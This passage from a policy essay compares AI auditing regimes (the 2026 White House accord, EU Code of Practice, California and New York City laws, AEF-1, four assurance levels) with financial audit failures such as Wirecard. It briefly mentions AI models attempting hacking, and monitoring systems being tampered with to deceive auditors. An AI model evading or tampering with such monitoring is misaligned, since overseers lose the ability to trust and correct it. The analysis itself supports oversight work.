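The most basic way to check a bank balance is to ask the bank. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not check directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. As in the French breast implant case, a certifier accepted what its client supplied even though it had the power to demand better evidence.

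EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts only after banks told it that documents about the company's money were false. By then journalists had been questioning Wirecard's business for years, and a special audit by KPMG had failed to verify much of its reported revenue. Germany's financial regulator had responded to the earlier press reports by banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

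In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it from taking on new audits of listed and similarly important companies for two years. Germany had already ended the extensions that let such companies keep the same audit firm for more than ten years. But the known failures at Wirecard had more to do with weak evidence, such as screenshots, than with how long EY had been the auditor, and a new firm would have made the same mistake if it had accepted the same evidence.

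### The White House accord

Rules for AI auditors are much newer and less detailed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The two-page document describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each developer monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks this, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

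The passages quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) use "independent" to describe the auditor, the assessments and the board committee without defining it. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, confirms that the accord does not define independence, specify who is qualified to do the work or set rules for conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire an auditor that helped design its safeguards, the kind of arrangement Congress banned for financial auditors after Enron.

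The auditor is also required to assess only whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they were designed to do enough. A monitor designed to catch half of the hacking attempts by a company's models would meet that standard if it caught half.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the same day to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

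The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the standards are due. Starting early could help if the auditors push for stricter standards, but the companies could also hire an auditor first and then write standards they know they can pass. In the meantime, each company can announce that it has an independent auditor, though this will show only that it has signed a contract.

### European, state and city rules

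Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause very widespread harm, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model before release and to give others access afterwards. Brundage and colleagues point out that the duty may depend on whether a developer can find qualified evaluators. The code also makes an exception for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

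Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could try to stretch them. The code reduces that risk by requiring the developer to explain to the EU's AI Office why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none. Since August 2026, the office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law. It cannot fine evaluators for careless work.

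California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The act does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that greatly exaggerated an outside evaluator's findings might break the law. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

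New York City has required independent audits of some AI hiring software since 2023. Its rules define independence clearly, but the definition is of little use if employers can decide that they don't need an audit. An auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software, or have a significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found only 18 audits. Many of the other employers may have been within the law, because it covers only software that largely determines a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

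The draft Great American AI Act in Congress has a part on independent verification, but as a draft it has no legal force. Earlier proposals would have rewarded developers for passing verification. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its original version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Such a reward would attract developers to certification quickly, but it could also recreate the problem with credit ratings, which issuers needed for legal reasons whether or not the ratings gave investors any information.

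### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for contracts between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment may not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods. Under the standard, reports must name the evaluator and state the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publishing.

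Following the standard would have answered most of the questions that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro left open about its unnamed testers. But the standard relies heavily on disclosure, so an evaluator with three days and poor access might still comply by disclosing those limits. Readers also need to know how much a given amount of checking can establish. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in January 2026.

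At level 1 (limited assurance), an evaluator spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. It can test several versions of the model, read the model's reasoning and see a little internal information. It may conclude that it found no sign of a particular danger in that time and with that access. It can't rule out that the model has abilities that only more skilful testing would reveal, or that the company hid something. Apollo had three days with Astra, less than even this level normally requires, which fits Apollo's refusal to draw a firm conclusion.

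A Level 2 (moderate assurance) audit takes at least several months and covers some of the developer's practices as well as its models. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, interviews staff and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It may conclude that the developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure. These checks should catch negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined. The auditor still has to assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it.

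At level 3, high assurance, an auditor has a multi-year contract, full access to the models and the right to examine any decision. It could state that the developer has carried out no large training run in secret, but sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems, could still mislead the auditor. At level 4, very high assurance, several independent teams would use tamper-resistant hardware, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They could confirm a claim even if the company was determined to cheat. This is roughly the level of assurance two rival countries would need to trust each other's promises about AI.

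Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 would require heavy investment, with level 3 possibly feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. A level describes how sure the auditor is, and an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. If companies advertise "level 3" as a mark of quality, customers could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

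### The rules compared

| Regime | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who punishes a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | Independent directors of the company | The company | Whatever the auditor needs; misleading it is illegal | The company must publish the opinion | The PCAOB, the SEC and the courts |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | Not specified | Not specified | No provision |
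| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify its choice | Not specified | Enough for a proper evaluation | The developer reports to the AI Office; the evaluator's rights depend on its contract | No provision for evaluators; the AI Office can fine developers |
| California's act | The developer, if it uses anyone | Not specified | Not specified | The developer must describe the evaluators' role | No provision for evaluators; the state can fine developers |
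| New York City's hiring law | The employer or software vendor | Not specified | Data on how the software treats applicants | The employer must publish a summary | No provision for auditors; the city can fine employers |
| AEF-1 | Set by contract | Anyone, if payment doesn't depend on the result | Set by contract, with limits disclosed | Set by contract, with limits disclosed | No provision |

None of the AI regimes in the table has a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors, although inspection is the part of the American system with the best evidence. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body that could inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation, under standards approved by the government. They suggest that donors, insurers and AI companies pay for public reviews of audit quality until such a body exists. One useful measure would be whether two auditors with the same evidence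 reach the same conclusion.

AI auditors could adopt another accounting rule without waiting for a new body to be set up. A financial auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors likewise draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Refusing would then harm the developer's audit result, whereas today it may only lead to a shorter report.

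### Who should pay the auditor?

Developers can pay quickly and in proportion to the work. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the companies involved. But an auditor who is paid regardless of its findings may still want next year's contract, which gives it an incentive to please the developer. In financial auditing, independent directors choose the auditor, and the auditor knows its work may be inspected. Both weaken that incentive but don't remove it.

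A pooled levy would collect money from all developers and let someone else assign the auditors. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would contribute $10 million, probably enough for continuous auditing at level 3. The pollution trial in Gujarat combined a central fund with other reforms, so it can't show what a levy would achieve alone. If an industry association ran the fund, it could favour lenient auditors, since all its members would benefit from them.

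Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural employers of auditors because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit. If it covers a developer for $500 million, a disaster that causes $10 billion of damage costs it no more than one that causes $500 million. Insurers may also refuse to cover the worst AI risks, and then they have no reason to pay anyone to study those risks.

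A regulator that paid auditors could also choose them and act on their findings. It could consider harms to third parties, which insurers and customers tend to neglect. But its budget and priorities would depend on politicians, who may want their country's AI industry to succeed. A levy like the PCAOB's would partly solve this because it doesn't need an annual vote on public spending, although the SEC still has to approve the PCAOB's budget.

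Donors already pay for much of METR's work, which lets it refuse developers' fees. They can fund research on unpopular questions and act faster than a legislature. But they can also stop giving, and some have ties to AI companies or strong views about the dangers of AI. It would also be odd for charities to pay indefinitely for safety checks on some of the world's most valuable companies.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a single funding scheme because there is so little evidence to compare them, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They would require funding from a source other than the developer only at level 3 and above. A mix of funding sources may work best in the meantime. For example, developers could pay for routine tests, while a levy or donors could pay a second team to recheck a random sample of those tests.

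### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are probably only a few hundred dedicated safety evaluators of advanced AI worldwide. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best have worked for a developer and own shares in it. Former employees may find their shares hard to sell because some of these companies have been private. Independence rules as strict as those in accounting could therefore leave audits to people who are independent but don't know what to look for. A developer could probably mislead such an auditor more easily than a knowledgeable one with a conflict of interest.

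Limits on income from a single client would also cause problems. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. If an evaluator earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would provide 16.7%, which exceeds both limits. To keep each company below 10%, the evaluator would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere. A large consulting firm could easily stay within the limits, as Andersen would have with Enron, but a specialist with no other ties to developers could exceed them.

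Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need looser limits, and suggest applying the strictest rules to the people who reach the conclusions. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company and should disclose indirect interests. Someone who recently left the developer could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, provided any shares they hold are disclosed. This arrangement might make the lead auditor a figurehead for a conflicted expert who does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings could help, since there is evidence from financial auditing that personal signatures improve results.

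The American audit firms that left the profession after Sarbanes–Oxley were mostly the weaker ones, which offers some reassurance about a smaller pool of evaluators. But auditing was a crowded profession, and nothing suggests that the AI experts who own shares are the least able. A better answer is to train more people and phase in the rules as their numbers grow. In the meantime, evaluators could publish every exception they make and the reason for it. Experiments on conflicted advisers showed that disclosure alone is a weak protection, so a second team should also recheck the work of anyone who receives an exception among the first.
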